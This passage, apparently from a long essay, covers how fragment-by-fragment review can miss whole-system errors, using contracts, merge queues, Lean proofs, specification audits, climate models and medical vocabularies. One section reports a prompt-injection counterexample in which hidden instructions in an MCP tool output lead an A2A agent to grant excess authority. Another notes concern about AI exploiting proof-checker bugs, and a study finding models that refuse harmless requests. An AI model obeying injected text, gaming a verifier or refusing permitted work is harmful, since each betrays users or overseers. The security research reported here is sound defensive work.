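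Verroios and Bernstein had workers summarize small pieces and combine the summaries into larger ones, then sent the information back down to the workers. Those workers' ratings were nearly as accurate as those of people who had read or watched everything, and much better than those of workers who saw isolated pieces. OpenAI's book summaries used a similar upward process, but without the downward step. Sending information back down could help a reviewer decide how much a fragment matters. It is less likely to reveal a contradiction between two small details, because a summary may leave out both.

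The Knowledge Accelerator, which Hahn, Chang and colleagues described in 2016, applied the same idea to writing. Crowd workers collected passages from web pages to answer a practical question, grouped them by topic, and turned the groups into an article. No worker had to understand the whole article. Raters generally preferred these articles to leading web pages on the same questions. This is evidence that people can produce a coherent article in pieces, but a pleasant and useful article can still contain errors. Like the subclaims in Ought's experiment, the passages can also mislead workers who see them out of context.

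Both systems follow a fixed workflow, in which designers decide the tasks and their order in advance. *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine, 2017) argues that this is a basic limitation for complex work, because no designer can foresee every change the work will need. The study covered 22 workers in six online teams developing websites. The workflows helped the teams coordinate, but often prevented workers from changing the plan when they discovered a problem with it.

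Results from six teams can't show that no workflow will ever be good enough, and building a website requires more invention than checking a finished object. But the designers of Circuitbot, one of the first games in DARPA's programme, had a similar experience. They found after the launch that each level covered too little of the program and that players focused too narrowly on single constraints. They built a new game, Dynamakr, in which players decided which sets of levels to solve and in what order, and software solved the levels. In fragment review, too, a reviewer may be the first to discover that the organisers have divided the artifact in the wrong place, so reviewers need a way to get the division changed.

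### AI agents and missing checkers

AI agents can now do many of these small tasks. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs one at a time without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The 20-disc puzzle takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Each agent proposed only the next move, and the system collected proposals until one move led the others by a set margin. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

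The result shows that voting can keep errors from building up over a very long task when agents are usually right about each step. But the researchers gave the agents a strategy in which the current position and the previous move determine the next one, so the moves are certain to fit together if every agent follows it correctly. When someone divides up a model of an electricity grid, the parts may not fit together even if each one is correct.

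Ammann's plan for ARIA, in which a proof checker tests the AI agents' work, is closer to DARPA's verification games. The agents could produce far more candidates than the games' 7,000 players did, but people would still have to do the work that DARPA's experts did.

Large numbers of contributors are much less useful when no checker exists. In Pipe Jam, one correct solution among 1,000 wrong ones is enough because software can recognise it. Distributed Proofreaders can manage without such software because its volunteers can settle most questions about a page by looking at the scan. A reviewer of part of a world model may have neither a mechanical test nor an original to compare it with, so other people have to judge the answer, and they may share the reviewer's misconceptions.

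An organisation without a checker can still use the idea behind the buzzsaw. Before approving a fragment, reviewers could list what they assumed about other fragments, and somebody could check each assumption with the people responsible for those fragments. Whoever reviewed the orbiter's trajectory software could have written that they assumed the thruster figures were in newton-seconds, and one question to the developers of SM_FORCES might have exposed the error.

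## When separate approvals guarantee the whole

A fragment's *contract* lists what the fragment assumes about its neighbours and what it guarantees in return. Once every fragment has a contract, reviewers who each check one fragment can sometimes establish that the whole is sound.

### The assume-guarantee rule

Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. For two components, M₁ and M₂, it goes as follows.

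1. M₁ guarantees G, provided that A is true.
2. M₂ guarantees P, provided that G is true.
3. So M₁ and M₂ together guarantee P, provided that A is true.

Suppose M₁ is a company's login service, which checks passwords and labels each request with the sender's name. M₂ is a file store, which looks up that name in a list of permissions. A is the assumption that nobody knows anyone else's password. G is the guarantee that every request reaching the store carries its sender's name. P is the property that nobody can open a file without permission.

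The reviewer of the login service needs to know only A and G, and the reviewer of the store only G and P, so neither has to read the other's code. In a larger system, someone also has to match each assumption with a guarantee, but that work grows with the number of connections between components, not with the number of possible combinations.

The rule works only if G means the same thing in both approvals. Suppose the first reviewer confirms that every request the login service passes on has the right name, but the store needs every request it receives to have the right name. These conditions are equivalent only if all the store's requests come through the login service. If a backup program also sends requests, and labels them all "administrator", both reviewers can be right about their own component while people open files they shouldn't. Someone also has to confirm A, which neither component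 ensures. If employees share passwords, the reasoning is still valid, but A is false and the files aren't protected.

Separate approvals are enough if each component meets its contract, every assumption in those contracts is either guaranteed by another component or true of the surroundings, and the guarantees together imply what people want from the whole.

The approvals must also all apply to one definite design. As with the three valve rules, each requirement might be met by some design even if no design meets them all.

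### Circular assumptions

The rule can fail when two components rely on each other. Suppose a company's door system deletes people from its staff list when they disappear from the payroll, and the payroll system deletes them when they disappear from the door system's list. Each system meets the contract "if the other list contains only current staff, so does this one". When Ann leaves the company, her name stays on both lists, so she can still open the door and still gets paid. Neither system has broken its contract, because the assumption in each contract was false.

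Circular reasoning can be valid if each claim relies only on what was true earlier. Suppose each component is guaranteed to be right at every moment, provided that the other was right until just before. If both are right at the start, neither can be the first to go wrong, so both stay right. The two staff systems can't be guaranteed in this way, because Ann's departure makes both lists wrong at once and neither system can detect it. The company can remove the circularity by having a manager report departures to the payroll.

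This argument doesn't work for guarantees that something will eventually happen. If two departments each promise to reply within a day of hearing from the other, both can keep their promises even if neither ever sends a letter.

### Secrets that leak only in combination

Some properties can be true of every part and false of the whole, even when the reasoning isn't circular. Suppose a company wants to keep secret whether it will bid for a rival. One program publishes the result of a coin toss. Another publishes the same result if the company will bid and the opposite result if it won't. Each output alone is a fair coin toss, so two reviewers could each prove that their program reveals nothing about the bid, but anyone who sees both outputs can tell whether the company will bid.

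The file store's guarantee is easier to preserve because a record of what happened is enough to show whether somebody opened a file without permission. Secrecy depends on what observers could have seen if the secret had been different, and this changes when they gain another source of information. In the late 1980s, the computer scientist Daryl McCullough showed that systems can each satisfy a plausible definition of secrecy and still leak when connected. McCullough proposed a stricter definition that still holds when systems are connected. Organisers who want to certify secrecy part by part therefore need to use such a definition, or tell each reviewer what every other part makes public.

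### Connecting agent protocols

AI agents communicate with tools and each other through protocols, which are shared rules for exchanging messages. For example, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools such as file readers, and the Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A) lets agents delegate tasks to one another. Developers often combine protocols, so the security of the combined system depends on whether one protocol guarantees what another assumes.

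In *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues examined five protocols and eight combinations of two. They turned the protocols' documents into mathematical models, then had a program search for counterexamples, which are short sequences of events that would break a security rule. The program found counterexamples for 30 of 43 security obligations that crossed the boundary between two protocols.

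The 43 obligations are rules the researchers derived for the eight combinations. Thirty-one concern attacks that cross the boundary, such as a malicious web page causing an agent to change a file. The other 12 concern the bridge, the software that carries information from one protocol to the other. For example, a bridge shouldn't create login credentials that nobody issued. The researchers also ran 40 checks on whether the models were well formed. All 40 passed, and the researchers rightly left them out of the total, since including them would have cut the failure rate from 70 to 36 per cent without making any combination safer.

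In one counterexample, an MCP tool returns text with hidden instructions, and a bridge passes the text to an agent that uses A2A. That agent then gives another agent more authority than it was supposed to have. Neither protocol's logs cover the bridge, so no complete record of this exists. None of the protocols makes anyone responsible for the bridge's security.

The models include an attacker who can plant instructions and forge descriptions of what a tool can do. A counterexample shows only that an attack is possible, so the 70 per cent figure does not estimate how often combined agents fail. The 13 obligations without counterexamples may still fail, because the program searched only up to 12 operations. The researchers confirmed problems in real software for two of the eight combinations, and the results for the other six come from the models alone.

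None of the protocols passed all of the researchers' checks when tested alone, although many of those checks went beyond what the protocols require. MCP does require servers to remove harmful content from tool outputs, but its official software did not, and all five test attacks got through. Because the protocols were themselves unsound, the study is not a clean test of whether sound parts can make an unsound whole. In the assume-guarantee rule's terms, G was often missing from the documents, or was stated there but false in the software.

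### Testing changes in the order they will land

Contracts require someone to write down what each part assumes. Programmers can partly avoid this by testing approved changes in the combination that will be merged into the shared code. Software that does this is called a merge queue, and Uber's SubmitQueue is one example.

1. A programmer's colleagues review a change and approve it.
2. The change enters the queue, and software works out which parts of the code it affects, including parts that depend on the ones it alters.
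3. Changes that affect separate parts go ahead independently.
4. If two changes affect the same part, SubmitQueue tests the later one both with and without the earlier one, because the earlier one may still fail.
5. Once the earlier change has passed or failed, only one of those two tests matters. SubmitQueue merges the later change if it passed that test and rejects it if it didn't.

Suppose one programmer renames a function while another adds a call to it under its old name. Each change works alone. When SubmitQueue tests the second change on top of the first, the program fails to build, and the second programmer has to correct the call before the change can go into the shared code.

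A merge queue doesn't have to test every combination of changes, because most will never exist. Sixteen pending changes could combine in 65,535 ways, but only 16 test results are needed to decide what happens to them. Nobody knows in advance which 16, so SubmitQueue predicts which changes are likely to pass and runs the most useful tests first, many at the same time. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues calculate that if 1,000 changes a day were tested one after another, at 30 minutes each, the last would wait more than 20 days.

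In one week before SubmitQueue's launch, Uber's iOS code passed all its tests only 52 per cent of the time. After the launch it always passed them, according to the same researchers. Programmers benefit because they no longer build on broken code. But a system that rejects whatever fails a test produces this result almost automatically, so the result isn't evidence that the code contains fewer errors of other kinds.

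A large change can take a long time to test and hold up the changes queued behind it. Uber's *Bypassing Large Diffs in SubmitQueue* proves that a later change can safely overtake it if the later change passes its tests whichever of the changes ahead succeed or fail. The proof assumes that the same code always gives the same test result. In practice, some tests pass or fail unpredictably, though Uber points out that this makes testing unreliable whether or not changes overtake each other. In May 2023, the first full month after Uber introduced overtaking in one of its main repositories, the 95th-percentile wait was 74 per cent shorter than in April.

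The number of outcomes to test doubles with each conflicting change ahead in the queue, so testing them all soon takes a lot of processor time. *CI at Scale* (Juloori, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an update to SubmitQueue that predicts how long each test run will take. SubmitQueue now tests every outcome only for changes that are likely to overtake others in the queue, and skips test runs that it probably won't need. Across three large repositories, the number of test runs per change fell by about 53 per cent, processor time by 44 per cent and the longer waits by 37 per cent. These figures compare the weeks before and after the update, so other changes at Uber may have contributed.

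The savings may not last. Lin, Juloori and Williams (2025) observe in *Slashing CI Costs at Uber* that AI coding assistants help engineers submit changes faster. More changes then arrive while earlier ones are still waiting, which makes overtaking more expensive again.

The update made SubmitQueue cheaper and faster, but a merge queue still can't catch an error that the tests don't cover. The hundreds of changes that together slowed Uber's app would still get through if no test measured the app's speed. A merge queue would also have accepted both of the orbiter's programs, because nobody seems to have written an end-to-end test. And letting changes to separate parts go ahead independently is safe only if the software detects every connection between those parts. Two programs that affect each other only while running, for example by exchanging data over a network, might look unrelated.

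The joining step can also introduce errors, so the assembled code can be wrong however carefully people reviewed each change. On 23 April 2026, a fault in the merge queue of GitHub, a website where many programmers store and review code, undid changes that had already been merged into the shared code. According to GitHub (2026), the fault occurred when the queue combined several pull requests using one particular method, and it affected 2,092 pull requests in 658 repositories. GitHub's *Incident with Pull Requests* (2026) puts the faulty merges between 16:05 and 20:43 UTC. The individual changes were still in storage, but GitHub could not safely repair every repository automatically.

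### Proofs that a machine checks

Mathematicians can use a stricter joining step than a test. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and its software checks them.

Each lemma (intermediate result) in a formal proof is a contract, with its hypotheses as the assumptions and its conclusion as the guarantee. Anyone who uses the lemma must prove that its hypotheses hold, and the checker verifies that proof. A result can depend only on earlier results, which rules out circular arguments. If every step passes, the conclusion follows, even if no person has read the whole proof.

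The largest demonstration so far came on 20 November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four grounds.

1. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully checked that the formal statement of the hypothesis was right.
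2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file without the proof, and two independent tools confirmed that this was exactly what Alpöge's code proved.
4. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Only the first of these depends on people understanding the mathematics. Sutherland (2026) quotes the statement, which is a couple of lines long, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The statement is that if the zeta function, which takes a complex number and gives another, is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of *s* is ½. A reader also has to know that the zeta function is defined correctly, but the definition is part of Mathlib, a library of mathematics that experts check. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*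 (2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis well over a year before the proof appeared, so nobody had to invent one to suit the proof.

Sutherland counts 175,187 separate files, so if each were reviewed separately, even very reliable reviewers would probably approve some faulty ones. One of the checking programs accepted the entire proof in just over three minutes.

### What the statement means

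The human part of the work is not always so short. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, gives an example of a statement that looks right but isn't. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A version that leaves out the word "positive" is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

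Nobody could prove that version, so someone would notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because the weaker statement may be easy to prove and still not be what anyone meant.

The formal statement may also be of a different result from the paper's main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which about 290 came with Lean code. Xena reports that in around 38 of those, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only one corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who knew only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

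Long definitions are harder to check. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The blog's writer had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on that list, and thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's system had proved it. That is reasonable evidence here because mathematicians already knew what the theorem should be. A new world model has no established theorem to be compared with, so its definitions need human readers even more, and those readers may misunderstand them.

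### Trusting the checker

A proof checker is a program, and it can have bugs. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026 and exposed several in Lean's kernel, the small program that ultimately accepts or rejects every proof. Some people worried that an AI system asked for a difficult proof might exploit a bug instead. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try this without being asked to.

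The usual protection is to run several separately written checkers and hope that they don't share a bug. As with N-version programming, this protects less if their programmers share a misunderstanding. Breitner therefore wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a false result. The proof assumes standard set theory, which mathematicians already rely on for most of their work.

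### Where proofs meet unverified code

Most software depends on a network or a disk, so a proof about such software has to include assumptions about how the network or disk behaves.

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined what happens when those assumptions are wrong in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They reviewed and tested three systems that run across several computers. The systems' developers had proved important parts of them correct, but the researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

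None of the bugs were in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Most were where verified code met unverified code, such as the code that handles the network and the disk, and others were in the specifications or the verification tools. For instance, a proof may assume that a program can always read back all of a file it has saved. That assumption fails if the power goes off during the save.

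The proofs worked as intended, and they also made the remaining bugs easier to look for. Fonseca's team built a tool to test the places where the proofs depended on outside assumptions, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Organisers who have contracts for only some fragments could similarly assign their best reviewers to the boundary between those fragments and the rest.

### Checking a proof by sampling

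The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, proved in the early 1990s, shows that anyone who has a formal proof can rewrite it in a longer form that a machine doesn't have to read in full. A machine has to read every line of an ordinary formal proof, but it can test the rewritten version by reading a small, fixed number of randomly chosen bits, no matter how long the proof is. A correct proof always passes. If the statement is false, any supposed proof of it fails at least half the time, so 20 independent rounds reduce the chance of accepting it to less than one in a million.

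The method works because the new form spreads every error over much of the text. A straight line gives a rough idea of how. Two points define a line, but if one is wrong, someone who checks only the other will miss the error. Suppose the writer has to give the line's height at 1,000 places instead. Two different lines cross at most once, so a wrong line has the wrong height in at least 999 of those places, and a single random check will almost certainly expose it. The real construction uses more complicated curves, and more random checks that the values lie on such a curve.

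Ordinary documents lack this protection. A wrong unit in a specification may appear in only one place, and someone who samples a few pages will probably miss it. Rewriting the document wouldn't solve this, because the method needs a complete formal proof to start from and tests only whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

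## Reviewing world models and specifications

Programmers can run a program to find out whether it works, and a proof checker can test every step of a proof. A specification is right if it matches what people want, and no machine can settle that. Scientists can compare a world model with observations, but the most important observations may not exist yet. Before anyone lets an AI system control an electricity grid, they need to know whether the model of the grid is right about situations that have never occurred.

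A statement in a model or specification can also look right but cause problems far from where it appears. Plans such as guaranteed safe AI rely on people to notice such problems, and therefore on how well people read formal statements.

### How well people judge formal rules

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 adults to judge rules for a simple game of capture the flag. A blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into red players, who never moved. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, such as "this must always be true" or "this must happen before a deadline". For each set of rules, participants chose one of three answers: the rules were valid, meaning that every plan that obeyed them would win; no plan could obey them; or a plan could obey them and still lose.

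Participants got an average of 13.6 out of 30 cases right, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the cases in the experiment were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent.

Participants tended to err towards approval. Most of their judgments were right when the rules were valid, but wrong when the rules allowed the blue team to lose. The researchers suspect that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Suppose a player must reach the flag within 20 steps and never touch an opponent. A winning plan obeys these rules, but so does a plan in which the player reaches the flag and then stands still, so someone who pictures only the winning plan will wrongly approve the rules.

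Participants didn't do clearly better when the symbols were translated into English or the rules were shown as a decision tree, although they preferred the English. They therefore probably had trouble working out what the rules allowed, not just reading the notation.

Thirteen participants were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems. Familiarity correlated modestly with higher scores (0.28), but these participants were very confident both when they were right and when they were wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. An organisation therefore can't safely rely on experts to flag the judgements they probably got wrong.

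The experiment may underestimate what trained reviewers can do. The task was new to every participant, and a wrong answer cost them only 67 cents. In an earlier experiment described by Siu and colleagues, students in a course on specification correctly interpreted symbols 89 per cent of the time, logical implications 79 per cent and incomplete operations 63 per cent. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed another team's data on students and researchers who already knew a similar logic. These people did better, perhaps because they only had to judge whether one sequence of events obeyed a rule. But they too had more trouble when the right answer was no.

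Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that described formal specifications as interpretable by humans, but none included a test in which anyone other than its authors interpreted the specifications it produced.

### What audits of specifications find

Experts with more time do better but still miss some faults. For *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,006 programming problems with formal specifications. Each specification has preconditions, which describe the inputs a program must handle, and postconditions, which describe the requirements its output must meet. The researchers wrote 91 of the specifications by hand, and an AI coding agent wrote the rest. At least two experts reviewed each problem, and the review took about seven minutes on average when the specification was AI-written.

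The team eventually corrected 132 specifications, or 13.1 per cent.

| How the fault came to light | Specifications corrected |
|---|---|
| General expert review | 45 |
| Automatic tests of postconditions | 60 |
| Expert review of postconditions that the tests couldn't cover | 13 |
| Expert review of preconditions | 14 |

The 60 specifications that failed the automatic tests had already passed the experts' general review. The researchers made the tests by pairing valid inputs with wrong outputs, some of which came from deliberately broken programs. A postcondition that accepted a wrong output was too weak. For example, in one problem the program must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 if the number isn't there. The original specification didn't rule out other negative positions, so it accepted −9 and −8 as an answer.

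In another problem, a program has to use up given numbers of tomato and cheese slices, or return an empty list if this is impossible. The specification required that a solution exist if the program returned two numbers. It should also have required the program to return two numbers if a solution existed, because a program that always returned an empty list could still meet the original condition. The two reviewers initially disagreed about this specification, and the correction replaced "if" with "if and only if".

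Disagreement between the two reviewers was a useful warning. They disagreed about 13 of the 1,006 sets of preconditions, and all 13 needed correcting. The review found 14 faulty sets in total, so both reviewers objected to only one, and a rule that required two objections would have missed the other 13. If each reviewer found about half of these 14, the capture-recapture formula estimates around 56 faulty sets in total, which would leave about 42 undiscovered. An estimate based on a single shared find is very unreliable, but so small an overlap gives little reason to think the review found most of the faults.

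Real requests for software changes are vaguer than these short, precisely worded problems. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write specifications for 500 such requests. Three AI auditors then looked for faults in each specification, which passed only if a majority accepted it on all five criteria. The auditors rejected 54.0, 40.0 or 38.6 per cent of the specifications, depending on which of three verification tools the model wrote them for.

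The most common fault by far was covering too little of the task. Suppose fixing a bug requires changing three functions, but the specification describes the correct behaviour of only two. A reviewer who receives either description will rightly approve it, but no one will review a description of the third function because there isn't one. Between 37 and 52 per cent of the specifications had this fault, while at most 6 per cent failed because they accepted a faulty version of a function they did describe.

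The auditors were language models, and Ma and colleagues treat their verdicts as evidence, not proof. The verdicts did correlate with test results, however. When the model wrote both a specification and a change to the code, the auditors rejected 92 per cent of the specifications where the change failed the project's tests, compared with 51 per cent where it passed. The auditors hadn't seen the change or the test results.

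A good specification also helps. The model solved about 95 per cent of the tasks when it was given a specification that the researchers had built with knowledge of the correct fix, up from 85 per cent without help. Part of the gain came from learning which parts of the code to change. When the model had to write its own specification first, it did no better than without one.

A successful proof doesn't expose a weak specification. In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) examined 14,936 machine-written specifications for Java programs that a verifier had accepted. Language models had written 95 per cent of them, and older tools the rest. Overall, 22.7 per cent had no postcondition, so they placed no requirement on the program's output. The rate ranged from about a third with two sets of prompts to under 3 per cent with another, and several of the models were old. Better prompts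 can evidently prevent most empty specifications, but weak ones are harder to spot. Misu and colleagues therefore test separately whether the preconditions and postconditions are too strict or too lax, so that whoever revises a specification knows which part to change and whether to tighten or loosen it.

### Climate models that drifted

Climate scientists have long joined world models that different specialists built. A climate model contains an atmosphere model and an ocean model, which exchange heat, water and momentum at the sea surface. Until the late 1990s, simulations of the present climate usually drifted from realistic conditions once scientists connected the two models.

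Gent explains in *Coupled Models and Climate Projections* how the mismatch arose. Scientists ran the two models separately, the atmosphere model with observed sea temperatures and the ocean model with observed winds and other weather data. The two runs gave quite different figures for the heat passing through the sea surface.

Suppose in one region the atmosphere model sends 100 watts into each square metre of sea, while the ocean model needs only 90 to stay at the observed temperature. Both figures might be within measurement uncertainty, so specialists could reasonably approve both models. Once scientists connect the models, each square metre of sea receives 10 watts too many, and the sea warms. The warmer sea changes the weather above it, which changes the heat flow again, and the simulated climate moves away from the real one.

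For years, modellers dealt with this with flux adjustments. In the example, they would subtract 10 watts at every step of the simulation. The adjustments did not correspond to any physical process, and according to the IPCC's *Working Group I* report of 2001, they were often as large as the average flows they corrected. Gent adds that in some models, the adjustment moved nearly as much heat northwards in the North Atlantic as the simulated ocean did.

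This joining step hid the errors in the parts. Modellers chose the adjustments to reproduce the present climate, so matching it was no longer strong evidence that the ocean and atmosphere models were right. The models were meant to predict how the climate would respond to more greenhouse gases, and an adjustment that suited today's climate might be wrong for a warmer one. The IPCC noted that models with and without adjustments had responded differently to such changes, but could not tell whether the adjustments or the underlying errors were responsible.

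Adjustments became less necessary as the components improved. In 1996, the American model CCSM1 ran for 300 simulated years without them, and its surface temperature drifted very little. Gent attributes this to improvements in the atmosphere model and especially the ocean model, which brought their separate figures for surface heat close enough to be compatible. The ocean's saltiness still drifted because the model did not represent rivers realistically. Modelling centres in Australia and Britain adopted two of the new ocean techniques and could then reduce or drop their own adjustments.

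Almost all climate models now run without flux adjustments, so they reproduce today's surface temperatures slightly less well. Most modellers accept this because the remaining errors are at least visible. But Masunaga, Miyakawa and colleagues (2023) report in *Flux Adjustment on Seasonal-Scale Sea Surface Temperature Drift in NICOCO* that a detailed model for seasonal forecasts still drifts because its components are out of balance, and they test a simple flux adjustment as a remedy.

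The separate tests were too easy in one respect, because they gave the atmosphere model observed sea temperatures, which only a perfect ocean model would supply. Besides comparing each component with observations, reviewers of a world model could compare neighbouring components' calculations of the same quantity, such as the heat crossing the sea surface, to find some mismatches sooner.

### Definitions with distant consequences

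Some world models consist mainly of definitions. SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary for patient records, defines many terms by their relations to others. A program called a classifier then works out which terms are special cases of which. Anything stated about a general term also applies to its special cases, so a single wrong link can affect many terms.

Anatomy is particularly tricky. Doctors want an inflamed finger to count as a problem of the hand, although a finger isn't a kind of hand. SNOMED CT solved this by giving each body part three entries: one for the entire part, one for its pieces, and one called a structure that covers both. "Hand structure" includes the fingers, so when an author links inflammation of the hand to it, an inflamed finger counts as a hand problem.

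If an author links "amputation of upper limb" to "upper limb structure", the classifier wrongly classifies anyone who has lost a finger as having had an upper limb amputated. The link looks reasonable to someone who reads only that entry, and so do the entries that place the finger in the hand and the hand in the upper limb. The error appears only when the classifier combines them.

*Getting the foot out of the pelvis* (Rector, Brandt and Schneider, 2011) examined how errors in SNOMED CT's hierarchies affected practical applications. The title refers to a false conclusion about anatomy. Rector and his colleagues argued that systematic correction was practical but needed methods like those of software engineering, and that anyone using the codes should be cautious until the errors were corrected. They also warned that attempts to compensate for the errors could make records harder to share.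 A workaround can make one application behave correctly while leaving the fault in place for others.

Mistakes in the hierarchy matter because researchers use it to find patients in health records. *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy* describes how widely they do this. With the faulty amputation link, a search for people who had lost an arm would also return people who had lost a finger.

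One mistake can spread far in Wikidata, a database that volunteers edit much as they do Wikipedia. Some of its statements declare two classes disjoint, meaning that nothing can belong to both. In *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata*, Doğan and Patel-Schneider (2024) counted about 10 million violations of these rules among items and classes in August 2024.

Most of the violations were repeats of the same problems. If a class breaks a rule, everything below it in the hierarchy breaks the rule too. The researchers therefore looked for the most general class in each group of violations, which they call a culprit. They found 14,480 culprits, and 10,656 of them came from a single confusion about the word "gene". Volunteers had used it both for a sequence of genetic information, which is abstract, and for the molecule that carries the sequence, which is concrete. Wikidata treats abstract entities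 and concrete objects as disjoint, meaning that nothing can be both.

"Gene" broke no rule, because it was listed only as abstract. The violations appeared in thousands of narrower classes listed as both genes and physical things. A reviewer of one of those classes could have confirmed that it was a gene and that it was physical, and found nothing to correct. Doğan and Patel-Schneider propose removing the links that make "gene" abstract, which would clear all 10,656 culprits at once.

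A violation shows that some statements conflict, but people still have to work out which one is wrong. Wikidata's entry for "linguistic rights activist" contained a simple local error, since someone had classified activists as a kind of social movement. In another case, the rule was wrong. It divided vehicles into land vehicles, watercraft, aircraft and spacecraft, with no overlap, which left no place for a seaplane. Changing the seaplane's entry to satisfy the rule would have made the database worse.

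### Principles that conflict

AI companies write specifications for how their models should behave, often as lists of principles in ordinary language. Suppose one principle is to respect users' choices and another is to protect their health. Most reviewers would approve both. If a user with diabetes asks for a plan to fast for a week, the model may be unable to follow both fully, and the specification may not state which should take priority.

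In 2025, Jifan Zhang and colleagues tested such specifications by generating scenarios that forced a choice between values. As *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports, they found contradictions and ambiguities in the specifications, and models that refused harmless requests. Even models trained on the same specification behaved differently. Strong disagreement between models was a good predictor of a problem in the specification.

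That gives reviewers a way to choose what to read. A specification with 50 principles has 1,225 pairs, too many for most teams to discuss one by one, but software can generate scenarios for every pair and send reviewers the ones where the models disagree. The method misses problems that every model resolves in the same bad way, and models from different companies tend to share mistakes. It can also raise false alarms. *Mind the Gap* studies how questioning a model differently changes the gap between the preferences it states and the ones it acts on, so some disagreement may come from how researchers pose the scenarios.

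Conflicts between principles also make it harder to say what a model's developers have approved. *Mind the Gap* points out that the people and algorithms that rank a model's answers during training have considerable discretion in resolving these conflicts. The reviewers who approved the principles may never see how the conflicts were resolved.

### Judging consequences as well as text

Reviewers find many of these errors more easily when they can see what a statement implies. A surgeon might not notice that an amputation is linked to "upper limb structure", but would immediately reject the conclusion that losing a finger means losing an arm. SNOMED CT's authors use this approach when they change the anatomy hierarchy. According to *What is the abdomen?*, they can run the classifier and check whether the effects on disorders and procedures make sense.

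Software can sometimes find the consequence that reveals an error on its own. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, checked formal versions of mathematical statements in Lean. One statement concerned the Fresnel integral, a function whose zeros are points in a plane. It assumed that a list contained every zero in one quarter of the plane, and that each zero was further to the right than the one before.

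The two assumptions can't both be true, though each looks harmless on its own. Some of the zeros lie ever closer to the left-hand edge of that region, so none is furthest left and the list can't have a first entry. For the same reason, you can't list the fractions ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on from the smallest upwards. Since no list fits both assumptions, any claim follows from them, so a proof of the statement establishes nothing. The original text ordered the zeros by their distance from the centre of the plane, which is possible.

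Every AI judge in the comparison accepted the faulty version. A mechanical check caught it by replacing the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one. The proof still worked, so it couldn't have depended on what the theorem was supposed to show. The fault was in a combination of reasonable conditions, as it was with the three valve rules.

Another statement faithfully translated a false claim, which was that for each suitable function, some fixed number *C* limits a certain error at every point *z* in a disc. A numerical check using the exponential function found a case where the limit required *z* ≤ *C* × *z*² for every *z* between 0 and 1. If *z* is a thousandth, *C* has to be at least 1,000, and if *z* is a millionth, at least a million, so no fixed number works. All the AI judges had accepted this statement too. A reader who had missed the fault in the general formula could confirm the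 counterexample with simple arithmetic.

These checks reduce errors but also flag more correct statements. On 471 statements, some of them deliberately altered, 15.7 per cent of those that GPT-5.5 accepted were wrong. When Mei and Douglas combined AI judges with the mechanical checks, that fell to 4.8 per cent, but the combination flagged 45 per cent of the correct statements, compared with 18 per cent for GPT-5.5 alone. The numerical check works only for statements that a computer can evaluate, and it can miss an exception at a point it doesn't test.

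Specifications in ordinary language need a different method. *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment* (Erata, Zhou and Huan, 2026) uses questions about particular cases. Suppose a company is replacing an old program and has written down what the program does. A question might be what discount applies to an order of exactly 1,000. One call to an AI model answers from the old code, and another answers from the document alone. If the code gives 15 per cent and the document gives 20, somebody has made a mistake about the boundary. If the document gives no answer, it has a gap.

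The researchers tested this on specifications for 15 programs from a credit-card system. An AI model revised the specifications seven times, using new questions each time, and the researchers measured progress with a separate set of 911 questions. The share of matching answers rose from 59 to 89 per cent. When the model reread the code and revised the specifications without questions, the share reached 82 per cent.

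Revisions also broke things that had been right. If *F* is the share of answers that match, and a revision repairs a share *π* of the mismatches but spoils a share *r* of the matches, the new share is

(1 − *r*) × *F* + *π* × (1 − *F*)

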